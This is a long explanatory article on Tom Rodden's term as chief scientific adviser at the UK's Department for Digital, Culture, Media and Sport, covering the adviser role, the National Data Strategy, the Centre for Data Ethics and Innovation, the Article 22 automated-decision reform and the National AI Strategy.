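# Tom Rodden as chief scientific adviser at the UK's digital and culture department: data and AI policy, 2019 to 2023

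## The post of chief scientific adviser and Rodden's appointment

Tom Rodden, a professor of computing at the University of Nottingham, was chief scientific adviser (CSA) at the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) from January 2019 to September 2023. A CSA is a senior expert, often an academic on secondment, who advises a department's ministers and officials on science and technology. DCMS was best known for museums, broadcasting and sport, but until February 2023 it also ran data policy and shared responsibility for artificial intelligence with the business department. During Rodden's term, DCMS published the National Data Strategy (2020), co-owned the National AI Strategy (2021) and sponsored the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert body on the responsible use of data and AI.

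Little of Rodden's advice is public, but the formal terms of his job are, and they give a fair idea of what it allowed him to do.

### What a departmental adviser does

The closest thing to a job description is the *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2020), which the government issued a year into Rodden's term. Under this guidance, a chief scientific adviser (CSA) typically ranks as a director or director general, the two grades below the permanent secretary who runs the department, and should sit on the department's executive board. The CSA directly advises and challenges the secretary of state, other ministers and policy officials. Other responsibilities include checking that the evidence behind policies is sound, overseeing scientific committees, producing a research and development strategy, and managing or overseeing science budgets. The CSA is also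 responsible for the department's Areas of Research Interest, a published list of the questions on which it wants research. The mix of responsibilities varies between departments.

Nothing on that list gives the adviser power to approve or stop a policy. According to the guidance, the role "derives authority from knowledge", along with personal standing in science and the ability to bring respected experts together. Ministers make the decisions because they answer to Parliament for them and must weigh the scientific evidence against cost, law and politics. A CSA with concerns about the department's science can raise them through the department's hierarchy and then, if necessary, with the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Both routes are inside government, which is probably one reason outsiders seldom hear of a disagreement.

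The 2020 guidance also called the CSA a "licensed dissident". In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025), a transcript of evidence from several departments, Chris Johnson, CSA at the science department, felt "slightly uncomfortable" with the phrase. Tamsin Mather, who was covering half of the role at the Ministry of Defence, said that people there thought more of a "critical friend". The current *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, updated in March 2025, uses "independent challenge function" instead.

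The Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads the network of departmental chief scientific advisers (CSAs), but is not quite their manager. He or she normally sits on the panel that recruits a CSA, has a say in the CSA's objectives, and discusses the role, grade and salary with the permanent secretary. Patrick Vallance, a former head of research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, held the post in 2018. He also headed the Government Office for Science, the central unit that supports the network and organises its weekly meetings. Vallance told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 11 December 2018 that the office had about 72 staff (*Work of the Science Minister and Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2018). Civil Service World reported that week that the office's annual budget had fallen from £6.8 million in 2012–13 to £4.5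 million.

Vallance told the MPs that his staff would find it very difficult to take part in every Green Paper (a government consultation document). He said that many of these papers concerned a single department, and that the CSAs had a role in those. Under that arrangement, a DCMS paper on data would have fallen to Rodden. The division was not strict, however, since Vallance was also preparing a short project of his own on global data trends and ownership.

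How much a CSA can do depends a good deal on access to ministers. Vallance met each CSA roughly once a month and asked whether they were getting the access they needed. "Some do and some don't," he told the committee. It is hard to establish how much access Rodden had. In May 2020 the department received a parliamentary question about how often the secretary of state had met its CSA between September 2019 and February 2020. The reply from John Whittingdale, a DCMS minister, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2020), opened with a list of the department's sources of scientific advice, including Vallance, other departments' CSAs and outside academics, rather than the number of meetings.

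Money and staff also matter, and DCMS was a minor department in both respects. Mather told the 2025 committee that the defence CSA managed a core budget of about £500 million and had 120 to 140 people. She also said that the CSA and an expert committee had halted a defence procurement, Morpheus, on technical grounds, so in some departments the adviser's judgement can come close to a decision. The nearest equivalent to the defence budget at DCMS was a research programme of up to £8.3 million over the three financial years from 2022/23, part of a set of actions that the CSA led with the director of analysis.

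### Rodden's career and appointment

Vallance started the recruitment within about two weeks of taking up his own post in April 2018. News of the result came out on the evening of 10 December, and he described it to the MPs the next day as "an outstanding appointment". Three days after the news, the University of Nottingham's *Computer Science Professor selected for top scientific adviser role* (2018) set out five duties. Rodden was to:

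- ensure that the best available science and technology advice supported the department's policies;
- advise ministers and senior officials on science and technology;
- give professional leadership to the specialists within DCMS;
- work with other CSAs on issues that crossed departments;
- build a network of scientific expertise, and keep government, academia and industry in touch with one another.

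Unlike the general guidance, the announcement does not mention a budget, a research strategy or a seat on a board. Press notices are short, so the omission does not prove that Rodden lacked them. The listed duties also do not include data or AI, which is striking given what the department later published. In his own statement, Rodden spoke of a vibrant creative economy, the country's cultural assets and staying "at the leading edge of the digital revolution".

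Rodden's career was more closely related to data and AI than the announcement suggests. He moved to Nottingham from Lancaster University in 2001. His main field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems to suit them. He also worked on computer-supported cooperative work, which covers the same questions for groups. He founded and co-directed Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham that studies the use of personal data in the digital economy. Its research covered social and ethical questions as well as technical ones, and the institute also helped policymakers keep up with new technology. Equator, an earlier collaboration that he directed, built some of the first mobile applications for tourism and worked with arts groups on media performances, so he also knew something about the department's tourism and cultural sectors.

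Rodden also had experience in research funding before he joined DCMS. According to his government biography, *Professor Tom Rodden*, he became deputy chief executive of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) in April 2016. EPSRC is the public body that funds university research in engineering, computing and the physical sciences. In April 2018 it became part of a new umbrella funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and Rodden's title changed to deputy executive chair. He was responsible for research strategy and led for UKRI on AI and e-infrastructure, the shared computing and data facilities that researchers use. This was probably his most relevant experience for AI policy, since it let him see British AI research as a funder.

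Research Professional News reported that Rodden would leave EPSRC on 11 January 2019 and start at DCMS the same month. The University of Nottingham's *Welcome to Professor Tom Rodden, new Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2023) dates the end of his term to September 2023, and he took up the university post on 2 October. In January, while Rodden was still at DCMS, Ounsworth (2023) had congratulated him on the university appointment in *Professor Tom Rodden is new Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research and Knowledge Exchange*. His successor at DCMS, *Professor Tom Crick MBE*, started in November 2023. Rodden therefore served about four years and eight months, at the upper end of the three to five years that is normal under the guidance.

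According to the university's notice, he also provided the scientific lead for "a range of government digital strategies". The notice's only example, the Events Research Programme, was a substantial piece of work but not a data or AI strategy. The programme monitored 37 pilot events during the Covid pandemic so that ministers could judge how to reopen venues.

### The "first permanent" adviser

Civil Service World wrote that Rodden would become the department's "first permanent CSA". Taken literally, this is doubtful, because DCMS had appointed a CSA ten years earlier. In September 2008 its permanent secretary, Jonathan Stephens, made Anita Charlesworth "Chief Analyst and Chief Scientific Adviser" after discussions with John Beddington, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. DCMS recorded the appointment in the terms of reference for its Science and Research Advisory Committee, which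 Charlesworth's first task was to set up. The same document lists nine areas in which the department needed expertise. Only one covers digital technology, and the others include heritage and conservation, ecology, and gambling addiction.

The post fell vacant in 2010. Two years later the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, concerned about the science of conserving buildings and collections, called for an appointment without further delay. It said failure to make one would be "negligent short-termism", according to UK Parliament's *Lords say DCMS failing to lead heritage science community* (2012). DCMS confirmed in July 2012 that it would not recruit a chief scientific adviser, and in September Chris Sharrock, a Treasury civil servant, started as head of analysis with responsibility to "lead on scientific advice", according to Research Professional News' *DCMS appoints civil servant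 to lead on science advice* (2012).

The Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, objected in a briefing for a Lords debate that October (its header is dated 2015, evidently in error). It complained that the job had dropped from Grade 3 to Grade 5 on the civil service scale, so the adviser would have no seat on the management board and no control over the research budget. It also said that scientific advice would be a small part of a much wider job. The group wanted a full-time adviser from outside government or, failing that, one shared with another department.

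DCMS went another five years without a CSA. One ministerial answer from this period, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave the department's "small size" as the reason. According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2017), Matt Hancock, then a DCMS minister, confirmed in September 2017 that there was still no CSA, though the position was under regular review. An interim CSA, Joe Butler, took up the post the following month. In Parallel Parliament's *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2018), another minister, Tracey Crouch, said that the department was "piloting" the role and that the interim adviser's first objective was to work out what it should consist of. The adviser and the secretary of state held no meetings between October and December 2017.

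At Vallance's hearing, the MP Stephen Metcalfe recalled that the DCMS post was originally going to be a six-month trial and asked whether it had become permanent. Vallance said that it had, and a little later explained that by "permanent" he meant a renewable three-year appointment rather than an interim one. (Since Rodden stayed for longer than three years, DCMS must have renewed or extended his term.) In that sense, the phrase distinguishes Rodden from Butler, but it distinguishes him from Charlesworth only if a CSA is someone whose whole job is scientific advice. The 2020 guidance gives some support to that definition, since it treats the CSA and the director of analysis as distinct roles, and Charlesworth combined the two. Rodden seems to have been the first holder who was neither interim nor also the chief analyst.

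### Other sources of advice on data and AI

When Rodden arrived, DCMS already had several other sources of advice on data and AI, most with a narrower brief than his. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has counted more than 70 scientific advisory committees and councils across government.

The most important body for AI was the Office for AI, the unit of civil servants that ran AI policy and later wrote the National AI Strategy. According to ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council*, it belonged jointly to DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Its staff worked on AI policy full time, while Rodden had to cover everything from broadcasting technology to sport.

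The Office for AI also provided the secretariat for the AI Council, an independent committee of unpaid experts from industry, universities and the public sector. Under the *AI Council Terms of Reference*, the secretaries of state of the two departments invited the chair to join, and together with the chair they invited the members. The Council met quarterly, and its chair was to meet both secretaries of state once a year. Departments had to respond to any recommendation by the Council's next meeting. Neither the duties announced for Rodden nor the CSA guidance gave him a comparable right to a response. The chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, a technology entrepreneur, and the government's *AI Council* page lists Mark Walport, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, among the members. In January 2021, the Council set out what outside experts thought a national AI strategy should contain.

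The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) sat under DCMS. It started work in November 2018, two months before Rodden did, and was "purely advisory", with no regulatory powers, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018). The DCMS secretary of state appointed the chair and members of its board, according to the terms of reference in *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). The centre's subject overlapped with Rodden's research on personal data more than any other body's did.

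The department's Science Advisory Council was the oldest and most general of these bodies. DCMS created it in early 2015, on the recommendation of an internal review, to provide independent scientific and technical advice while the department had no CSA. Muffy Calder, a senior academic at the University of Glasgow, chaired the council. Its members came from outside the civil service and were experts in museums, heritage, wireless technology, the creative economy, sports psychology and public health. The council met about six times a year and reported to the department. In 2021 Rodden's office set up a larger pool of specialists, the College of Experts.

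Data policy concerned the government's own records as well as the economy. The *Terms of Reference for the Data Advisory Board (January 2019)* (2019) gave a board of senior public officials strategic oversight of the National Data Strategy in the month Rodden started work. DCMS also had its own data policy officials. In December 2020, three months after the department published the strategy, Rodden was a guest at a meeting of the prime minister's Council for Science and Technology (CST). The *CST meeting summary December 2020* lists him next to Susannah Storey, the DCMS director general for digital and media policy, and Philip Earl, its deputy director for data.

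## The National Data Strategy and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

DCMS published the National Data Strategy on 9 September 2020, twenty months into Rodden's term. It was the department's main statement on data during his term, and it led to a new remit for the CDEI and an attempt to rewrite data protection law. No published document found so far names Rodden as a contributor.

The department had gathered most of its evidence in 2019. According to DCMS's *National Data Strategy* (2020), it launched a call for evidence that June, received over 100 responses, and held 20 roundtables and workshops with representatives of more than 250 organisations, and it also used published research. Checking the evidence behind policy was part of a CSA's job, so Rodden would most likely be mentioned in this account, but it does not refer to him or his office. Government papers seldom credit individual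 advisers, so he may still have commented on drafts, though his title alone is not evidence that he did.

### What the strategy contained

DCMS built the strategy on four "pillars", the conditions it thought necessary for using data well. Data foundations meant keeping records in standard formats on modern systems, so that people could find and reuse them. Data skills covered teaching in schools and throughout working life. Data availability meant better access to data and more sharing between public bodies, companies and charities. Responsible data required people to use data in a lawful, secure, fair and accountable way.

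From the pillars DCMS derived five "missions", or priorities for action:

- unlocking the value of data across the economy;
- securing a "pro-growth and trusted" data regime, meaning data protection rules that the public trusts and that do not burden the average company too much;
- transforming the government's own use of data;
- keeping the infrastructure behind data, such as data centres, secure and resilient;
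- championing the flow of data between countries.

Oliver Dowden, the secretary of state, wrote in the foreword that the strategy treated data as an opportunity to embrace rather than a threat to guard against. He called the strategy a framework and "not the final answer". DCMS published it as a consultation, which closed in December 2020 after 13 weeks, with 282 responses.

### The critics and the government's reply

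The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in *DCMS National Data Strategy* (2021) that DCMS had taken on too much. It called data "too broad and varied a set of issues" for one national strategy. It said that access to companies' data and the carbon emissions of data centres, for example, needed separate answers. Some of the aims also conflicted. DCMS wanted the EU to recognise British data protection as "adequate", which allows personal data to flow freely from the EU, but it was also exploring ways to depart from EU rules.

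The institute would have started with the public sector's own data, where only the government can act. One of its proposals was a free and open list of postal addresses. Denmark had spent about €2 million on opening up its address data and gained €62 million in direct benefits between 2005 and 2009.

The institute also complained that nobody was clearly in charge. Responsibility for the government's use of data was moving back from DCMS to the Cabinet Office, but the strategy stayed with DCMS. A third body, the Office for National Statistics, was hiring the director of the planned platform for linking government data. The post of chief data officer had been empty since 2017. This objection seems the more damaging of the two, because DCMS had published a plan for other departments' data without the authority to carry it out.

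Other critics were more concerned about the people the data described. medConfidential, a group that campaigns to keep health records confidential, found "too little emphasis placed on social dynamics" and almost nothing about harm. It objected that the first mission protected only people's data rights and companies' intellectual property, when other rights, such as medical confidentiality, were also at stake. It wanted the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to answer to the Ministry of Justice instead of DCMS, because it thought a department that promotes the use of data should not sponsor the body that polices that use.

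In *Understanding the social impact of the National Data Strategy*, a draft briefing for non-specialists, Rachel Coldicutt (2020) warned that the strategy "risks centralising power and entrenching many structural biases". She argued that DCMS promised a fairer society without defining fairness, and treated data about roads and bridges much like data about families in difficulty. Combining several incomplete records about a person does not produce an accurate one. She cited the algorithm used for A-level results in 2020 as a case where grouping people by their data had limited their chances. Her proposals included specialist data commissioners to speak for minority communities.

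The government replied on 18 May 2021. In *Government response to the public consultation on the National Data Strategy*, Whittingdale (2021) told Parliament that the feedback had confirmed the framework was "fit for purpose". He also said that many respondents wanted to stop treating data use mainly as a threat. Dowden had made the same point in the foreword before the consultation opened, and "many" does not specify a number, so the statement is weak evidence that the consultation changed or tested the government's view. The law firm Wiggin also reported the government's finding that respondents tended to agree with the pillars and missions.

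DCMS therefore kept its single, broad framework. It did more to address the institute's complaint about responsibility. The Open Data Institute (2021), which DCMS was funding at the time, reported plans for a steering group across departments and a government chief data officer in the new Central Digital and Data Office. DCMS's main response on social effects was a National Data Strategy Forum to bring in "a diverse range of perspectives". Coldicutt had wanted independent commissioners, but Computer Weekly's *Government response to National Data Strategy consultation* reported that the forum's chairs would be Whittingdale, a minister, and Sue Daley, a director of the technology trade body techUK.

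### How the CDEI worked

The consultation had also asked whether the CDEI should have a bigger role. Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data firm, led the centre's original board, which included the fertility scientist Robert Winston and Patricia Hodgson, a former head of the communications regulator Ofcom. According to Diversity UK's *New board for Centre for Data Ethics*, its task was to find gaps in the governance of data-driven technology, set out best practice and advise the government on where it needed new policy or regulation.

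DCMS changed the centre's board and its task in 2021. In September the CDEI (2021) announced a "refreshed" board and said the centre would now concentrate on "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world" and on the priorities of the National Data Strategy. The centre was to pursue its aims through joint projects with outside organisations, according to the terms of reference in *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. The board's listed duties were to contribute expertise to these projects, help choose them, build partnerships and raise the centre's profile, but they did not include advising ministers on gaps in the law.

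The new board also had little formal control. It was not accountable for the budget or daily operations, and it did not give final approval to publications. Disputes between the board and the centre's executives went to a DCMS director general and, if necessary, to the secretary of state, who had appointed the board's members. A minister had to attend at least one meeting a year. Edwina Dunn was still interim chair in January 2022, eight months after the government said it was recruiting a new chair.

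One of the centre's best-known products was its roadmap for AI assurance, meaning checks such as audits and certification that help a buyer or regulator judge whether an AI system works as its developer claims. In a Royal Society discussion recorded in *Delivering the AI Strategy* (Elliott, 2022), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones credited the centre with a plan for international standards and an "ecosystem" of assurance tools. He also mentioned its guidance on AI in the public sector and a pilot AI Standards Hub. Since the centre could only advise, the roadmap depended on companies and standards bodies adopting it.

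The centre's minutes are one of the few public records of who represented DCMS on data ethics. The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2020) list two guest speakers at a November meeting: James Snook, the department's director of cyber security and data policy, and Philip Earl, its deputy director for data. Earl came again in January 2021, when Dowden attended, according to the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2021). He also attended that October with Julia Lopez, by then the data minister. At the January 2022 meeting, the guest came from the Office for AI, according to the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2022). The department's regular representative at these meetings seems to have been Earl, a policy official, rather than its scientific adviser.

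The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, but the centre and its staff carried on. CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), a blog post from later that month, still described the centre as leading the government's work on trustworthy use of data and AI. The centre no longer belonged to Rodden's department, because data policy had moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February. In 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

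### The dispute over Article 22

The second mission, a "pro-growth and trusted" data regime, led to the sharpest argument of the period, over Article 22 of the UK GDPR. This was the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Article 22 restricted decisions that a machine made alone and that had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. For example, a bank could let software refuse a mortgage without an employee considering the application only under one of a few exceptions, such as when the decision was necessary for a contract or the customer had explicitly consented. The customer could then usually ask for a person to reconsider. Article 22 did not apply if an employee had genuinely weighed the software's score before deciding.

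The article therefore limited when an organisation could leave a decision to a machine and gave people a way to challenge the result.

In 2021 the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, a group led by the Conservative MP Iain Duncan Smith that looked for ways to loosen regulation after Brexit, wanted to scrap the article. According to Tech Monitor, the taskforce thought the article made it "burdensome, costly and impractical" to automate routine processes with AI. It preferred a test of whether automated profiling served a legitimate or public interest. If ministers found removal too radical, the taskforce wanted them at least to permit automated decisions and drop the human review.

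In September 2021 DCMS consulted on the idea, which was not yet a firm proposal, in a paper called *Data: a new direction*. According to the text reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review*, DCMS asked how far respondents agreed with the taskforce and said that the government was still seeking evidence. DCMS itself argued that organisations could not be certain when the safeguards applied, and that this might discourage them from using AI.

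That argument had some merit. The law firm HSF Kramer (2021) asked how much human input would take a decision outside the rule, and what happens when a person decides after an algorithm has narrowed the options. Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals questioned the safeguard's value, telling Tech Monitor that a human reviewer is very unlikely to overrule a credit score because doing so could bring liability or discipline.

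Unclear wording, however, justifies redrafting a rule but not necessarily abolishing it. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, told Tech Monitor that Article 22 covered so few decisions that removing it could do little for innovation. Even techUK's head of policy said the industry had not been calling for its removal. Privacy Laws & Business' *Data reform* reported that the ICO, the regulator, instead suggested extending the article to all automated decision-making, including systems that only assist a person.

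Clement-Jones made a similar argument at the Royal Society on 23 February 2022. He listed the removal of Article 22 among the decisions that could hold AI back, and called for a wider article that would also cover inferred data, meaning what a system deduces about someone. He also argued more broadly that regulation can stimulate innovation when it earns public trust. Elliott's summary of Rodden's talk at the same event includes a call for effective AI governance but does not mention Article 22, which is not evidence that Rodden supported or opposed its removal.

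In June 2022, the government dropped the proposal to remove Article 22. Its consultation had drawn 2,924 responses, and the "vast majority" of those who answered this question opposed removal, according to the UK government's *Data* (2022). Respondents described human review as a key safeguard. People would keep the right to challenge an automated decision, but the government also announced that Article 22 would become "a right to specific safeguards" instead of a general prohibition on such decisions.

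A first bill to make this change fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government revived the proposal in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, so the policy outlasted both Rodden's term and the government he had served. Clement-Jones tried to strike out the clause in December 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records that Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd supported him and called the "watering down" of Article 22 a retrograde step. Clement-Jones objected at a later stage, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, that individuals would now have to enforce their rights, whereas previously companies had to show why automation was permissible.

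He did not succeed. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This clears up some of the confusion over wording but leaves "meaningful" open to argument. Holmes, another member of the Lords, noted that the clause allowed the secretary of state to define the phrase by regulation. A minister can therefore change how many decisions the safeguards cover without a new Act.

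The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox described the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The bank in the example no longer needs one of the old exceptions to let software refuse a mortgage, but it must still let the customer contest the refusal and ask for a person to step in. Tighter limits remain where a significant decision relies on "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity. The law firm Littler expects the change to make automated decisions much easier for employers in Britain than in the EU.

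### Rodden and REPHRAIN

Rodden's name appears on the website of REPHRAIN, the National Research Centre on Privacy, Harm Reduction and Adversarial Influence Online, whose work is close to that of DCMS. The centre studies how to protect people online. It began as a three-year, £8.6 million project funded by UKRI and led by the University of Bristol, and based its missions partly on the department's 2019 Online Harms White Paper, the plan that preceded online safety legislation.

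The REPHRAIN centre's page on Rodden identifies him as the DCMS chief scientific adviser and summarises his career, but gives him no role in the centre. He is not now listed as a member of its External Advisory Group, and the published programme for its launch in October 2020 does not include him. He may have spoken at another event or advised the centre informally. The page is not enough to show that he helped shape the centre's research or the department's policy on online harms.

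## The National AI Strategy and what Rodden said about it

Rodden left a clearer public record on AI than on data. On 23 February 2022, five months after the government published the National AI Strategy, he spoke about it at the Royal Society in London. An article based on the talk came out that July. The talk and article are the fullest public statement of his views found from his years at DCMS. He was explaining a plan that the Office for AI had written.

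### From the AI Roadmap to the strategy

In January 2021 the UK AI Council, the government's independent committee of AI experts, made 16 recommendations in its *AI Roadmap*. It wanted ministers to "double down" on recent investment and to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. It noted that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI up to 2025, and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. It also recommended a ten-year training programme, better access to data, and help for companies of every size in buying AI. The Council suggested a Public Interest Data Bill, which would make automated decisions more transparent, give the public a say in them and allow sanctions. It accepted that the government could not do all this at once, so its central request was for a national strategy to set priorities and a timetable.

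The government answered in September 2021 with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It had three pillars:

- **Investing in the long-term needs of the AI ecosystem**, meaning the researchers, companies, investors, data and computers on which the field depends. The government promised a national research programme, new visa routes and a review of how much computing power the country needed.
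- **Ensuring AI benefits all sectors and regions.** The main commitments were research into how AI spreads through the economy, a programme for industries that made little use of it, and a draft strategy for health and social care.
- **Governing AI effectively.** The government promised a white paper on regulation, a transparency standard for algorithms in the public sector, the CDEI's roadmap for AI assurance and a pilot AI Standards Hub.

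The white paper mattered most for regulation. Since 2018 the government had left AI to existing regulators, reasoning that the harm a system can do depends on how it is used. In the strategy it admitted that this could produce contradictory rules, overlaps and gaps. It would now consider whether to keep this approach, remove some existing rules, or add new ones that applied across sectors. When Rodden spoke, the government had not yet announced its choice.

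### What the strategy said about long-term risk

Most of the strategy was about growth, skills and the AI of the time, but two passages dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the section "The longer term", the government recalled that past promises about AI had always remained "about 20 years away", but wrote that concern about safety, and about systems whose aims do not match human ones, was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It would give priority to the effects of existing systems, but would also watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously and try to steer AI in a peaceful direction.

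The governance pillar turned this into two actions. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would consult defence, national security and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Both were commitments to study the problem, and none of the pillar's ten actions would have required a company to test an advanced model or limit its development. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), concludes that the government's main regulatory concerns at this point were still bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs.

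### What Rodden argued

The Foundation for Science and Technology, which runs policy discussions, organised the Royal Society event. Three written records of Rodden's talk survive: his slides, Elliott's summary, and Rodden's article in the foundation's journal, *Ensuring AI is embedded in all sectors and regions*.

The slides follow the strategy closely, sometimes word for word. For example, both refer to "high potential, lower-AI-maturity sectors". Rodden was presenting the policy as a government adviser, so his agreement with it is weak evidence of what he personally thought. The remarks that are in the article but not on the slides, such as his comments on philosophy, competing guidelines and companies as AI superpowers, are probably a better guide.

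**Investment.** Rodden said the government had already invested £2.3 billion in AI and must not "take the foot off the accelerator", because the technology was advancing quickly. It is unclear how much more he wanted. In the article he said that this level of support had to continue, but Elliott reported that he called for "doubling down", a phrase from the Roadmap. The £2.3 billion covered spending since 2014, or very roughly £330 million a year, on projects as varied as an NHS laboratory and self-driving vehicles. Rodden did not say which of these had worked. According to his slides, the level of future investment would be set out in an action plan that the government had yet to publish.

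Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who co-chaired the government's 2017 AI review, made a more specific complaint. She said in *Embedding AI everywhere and at every level* that Britain tends to fund something for five years and then expect business to cope alone. A larger budget would not fix that problem, which is about how long the funding lasts.

Rodden said the AI ecosystem "does not simply emerge, it needs to be grown". He wanted the government to coordinate research funding, train people at every level and move university discoveries into commercial use faster. This is a reasonable case for public support, since a company has little reason to pay for training that will also benefit its competitors. But it does not address how Britain would keep what it developed. In the strategy, the government presented the protein-folding system built by DeepMind, a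 London company, as a national success, but Google had owned DeepMind since 2014.

According to Elliott, Rodden's key question was "Whose AI do we want?" In the article, Rodden said that Britain did not want an AI that "reflects a privileged, white middle-class view". In a government survey cited in the strategy, 53% of firms had no women among their AI staff and 40% had nobody from an ethnic minority. Hall agreed with Rodden and pointed to scholarships for under-represented groups on courses that retrain graduates in AI.

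Geraint Rees, who led on AI at University College London, pointed out that some diseases are more common in some groups, so a medical system that treats everyone identically may be less accurate. Doctors may also disagree about a diagnosis, which leaves no reliable answer to check the system against. A more diverse team might notice such problems sooner, but recruitment alone would not solve them, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as fair.

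Rodden wanted small and medium-sized companies in every sector to adopt AI, and he recognised that many could not hire an expert, let alone set up a department. He proposed giving them access to shared skills and expertise, but did not say who would provide it. The AI Council had been more concrete, citing Scotland's Data Lab, which had put about £12 million into 120 joint projects between companies and AI specialists. Access to data was another problem. Hall said that many small companies thought they could not compete fairly with firms that already held large amounts of it.

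Rodden welcomed ARCHER2, the new national supercomputer, and said the country needed computing on that scale. The government had acknowledged in the strategy that Britain lagged behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany in large-scale computing. It had also noted that different kinds of AI need different hardware, so one large machine would not meet every need.

The article covered more kinds of data than the slides, which mention only "open and machine-readable government datasets", meaning records that anyone may reuse. In the article, Rodden wanted to work out the best way to use "Government datasets and the data of our citizens". Personal data raises questions of consent and confidentiality that open data mostly does not. Rodden did not discuss these questions in the article, although his own research institute had studied them for years.

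**Defining AI.** In the article, Rodden traced many of AI's difficulties to philosophy rather than mathematics, and wanted a more careful analysis of what "AI" and "intelligence" mean. The government's working definition in the strategy, for example, described AI as machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", but which tasks those are changes as machines improve. In the discussion after the talks, the panel recalled the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that once AI works, people stop calling it AI. Rodden offered no definition of his own. Lawmakers can sometimes regulate AI without defining it. Article 22, for example, covered decisions that a machine made alone, whatever the technology.

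Rodden warned that the "emerging technical AI superpowers may not be nation states" and that Britain might have to rethink its approach to international cooperation, which governments usually treat as a matter between countries. This was his most far-sighted point, though he did not say what a new approach would involve. The panel suggested the Global Partnership on AI as a forum for dealing with multinationals, but the partnership's members were governments, so this only partly addressed his concern.

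### The standards problem

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something well, such as testing a product or documenting its data. Standards are usually voluntary. Experts, mostly from industry, negotiate them in international bodies. They are useful because a buyer who sees that a product meets a standard does not have to inspect it from scratch.

Rodden saw two obstacles to doing this for AI. The first was deciding what counts as AI. A standard that covers every program that does something clever will burden ordinary software, but if it covers only particular techniques, developers may move on to new ones before it is finished. The second was the number of organisations already at work, each with its own perspective. He warned that someone building or using an AI system might have to choose between "six or seven different guidelines".

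He did not list them, but a company selling diagnostic software to a hospital in 2022 could plausibly have encountered about that many. The strategy mentions the data protection regulator's framework for auditing AI, the medicines regulator's oversight of medical products, guidance on AI ethics in the public sector and the government's rules for buying AI. It also mentions European documents on AI security and a planned international standard for managing AI. Some of these deal with different risks, so the company might need several at once. Where they overlap, the company could pick the easiest, and the hospital would then struggle to compare competing products. The cost of working this out would fall hardest on the small firms that Rodden wanted to help.

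He answered that "some degree of coordination will be essential" and that government should provide it. He gave little argument for why it should be government. The best case is probably that no regulator or standards body has authority over the others, while government deals with all of them and is itself a large customer. In his slides, he proposed using the public sector as an example of good practice. But government had also written several of the competing guidelines, and it could not dictate what went into an international standard. Rodden wanted Britain to "embed our values" in standards that other countries would also have to accept, but he did not say what should happen if they refused.

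In *Creating the best framework for AI in the UK*, Lord Clement-Jones favoured relying more on law. He called for risk-based regulation across all sectors, with common standards for impact assessment and audit, and continuous monitoring of higher-risk uses. This would give companies a stronger reason to converge than voluntary coordination does. The panel was more cautious about central control. According to *The debate*, the journal's summary of the discussion, a single regulator would probably not be enough, and areas such as medical data might need their own.

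### The AI Standards Hub

The government's main attempt at coordination, the AI Standards Hub, was already under way when Rodden spoke, so it cannot have resulted from his talk, although he may have advised on it earlier. The government announced the pilot in January 2022 in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead it, with support from the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement. The Hub formally launched on 12 October 2022 with support from DCMS and the Office for AI, according to the Bayes Centre's *AI Standards Hub recently launched by Turing*.

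The Hub keeps a database of AI standards, carries out research and helps small firms and civil society groups take part in writing standards. Oxford Information Labs (2023) evaluated the pilot and found that nearly 70% of survey respondents thought it was already helping the British AI community to influence standards. Interviewees called it a trusted "one-stop-shop". These opinions do not establish that builders faced fewer guidelines or found it easier to choose between them. The Turing Institute still called the field "difficult to navigate" in a project description on the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025).

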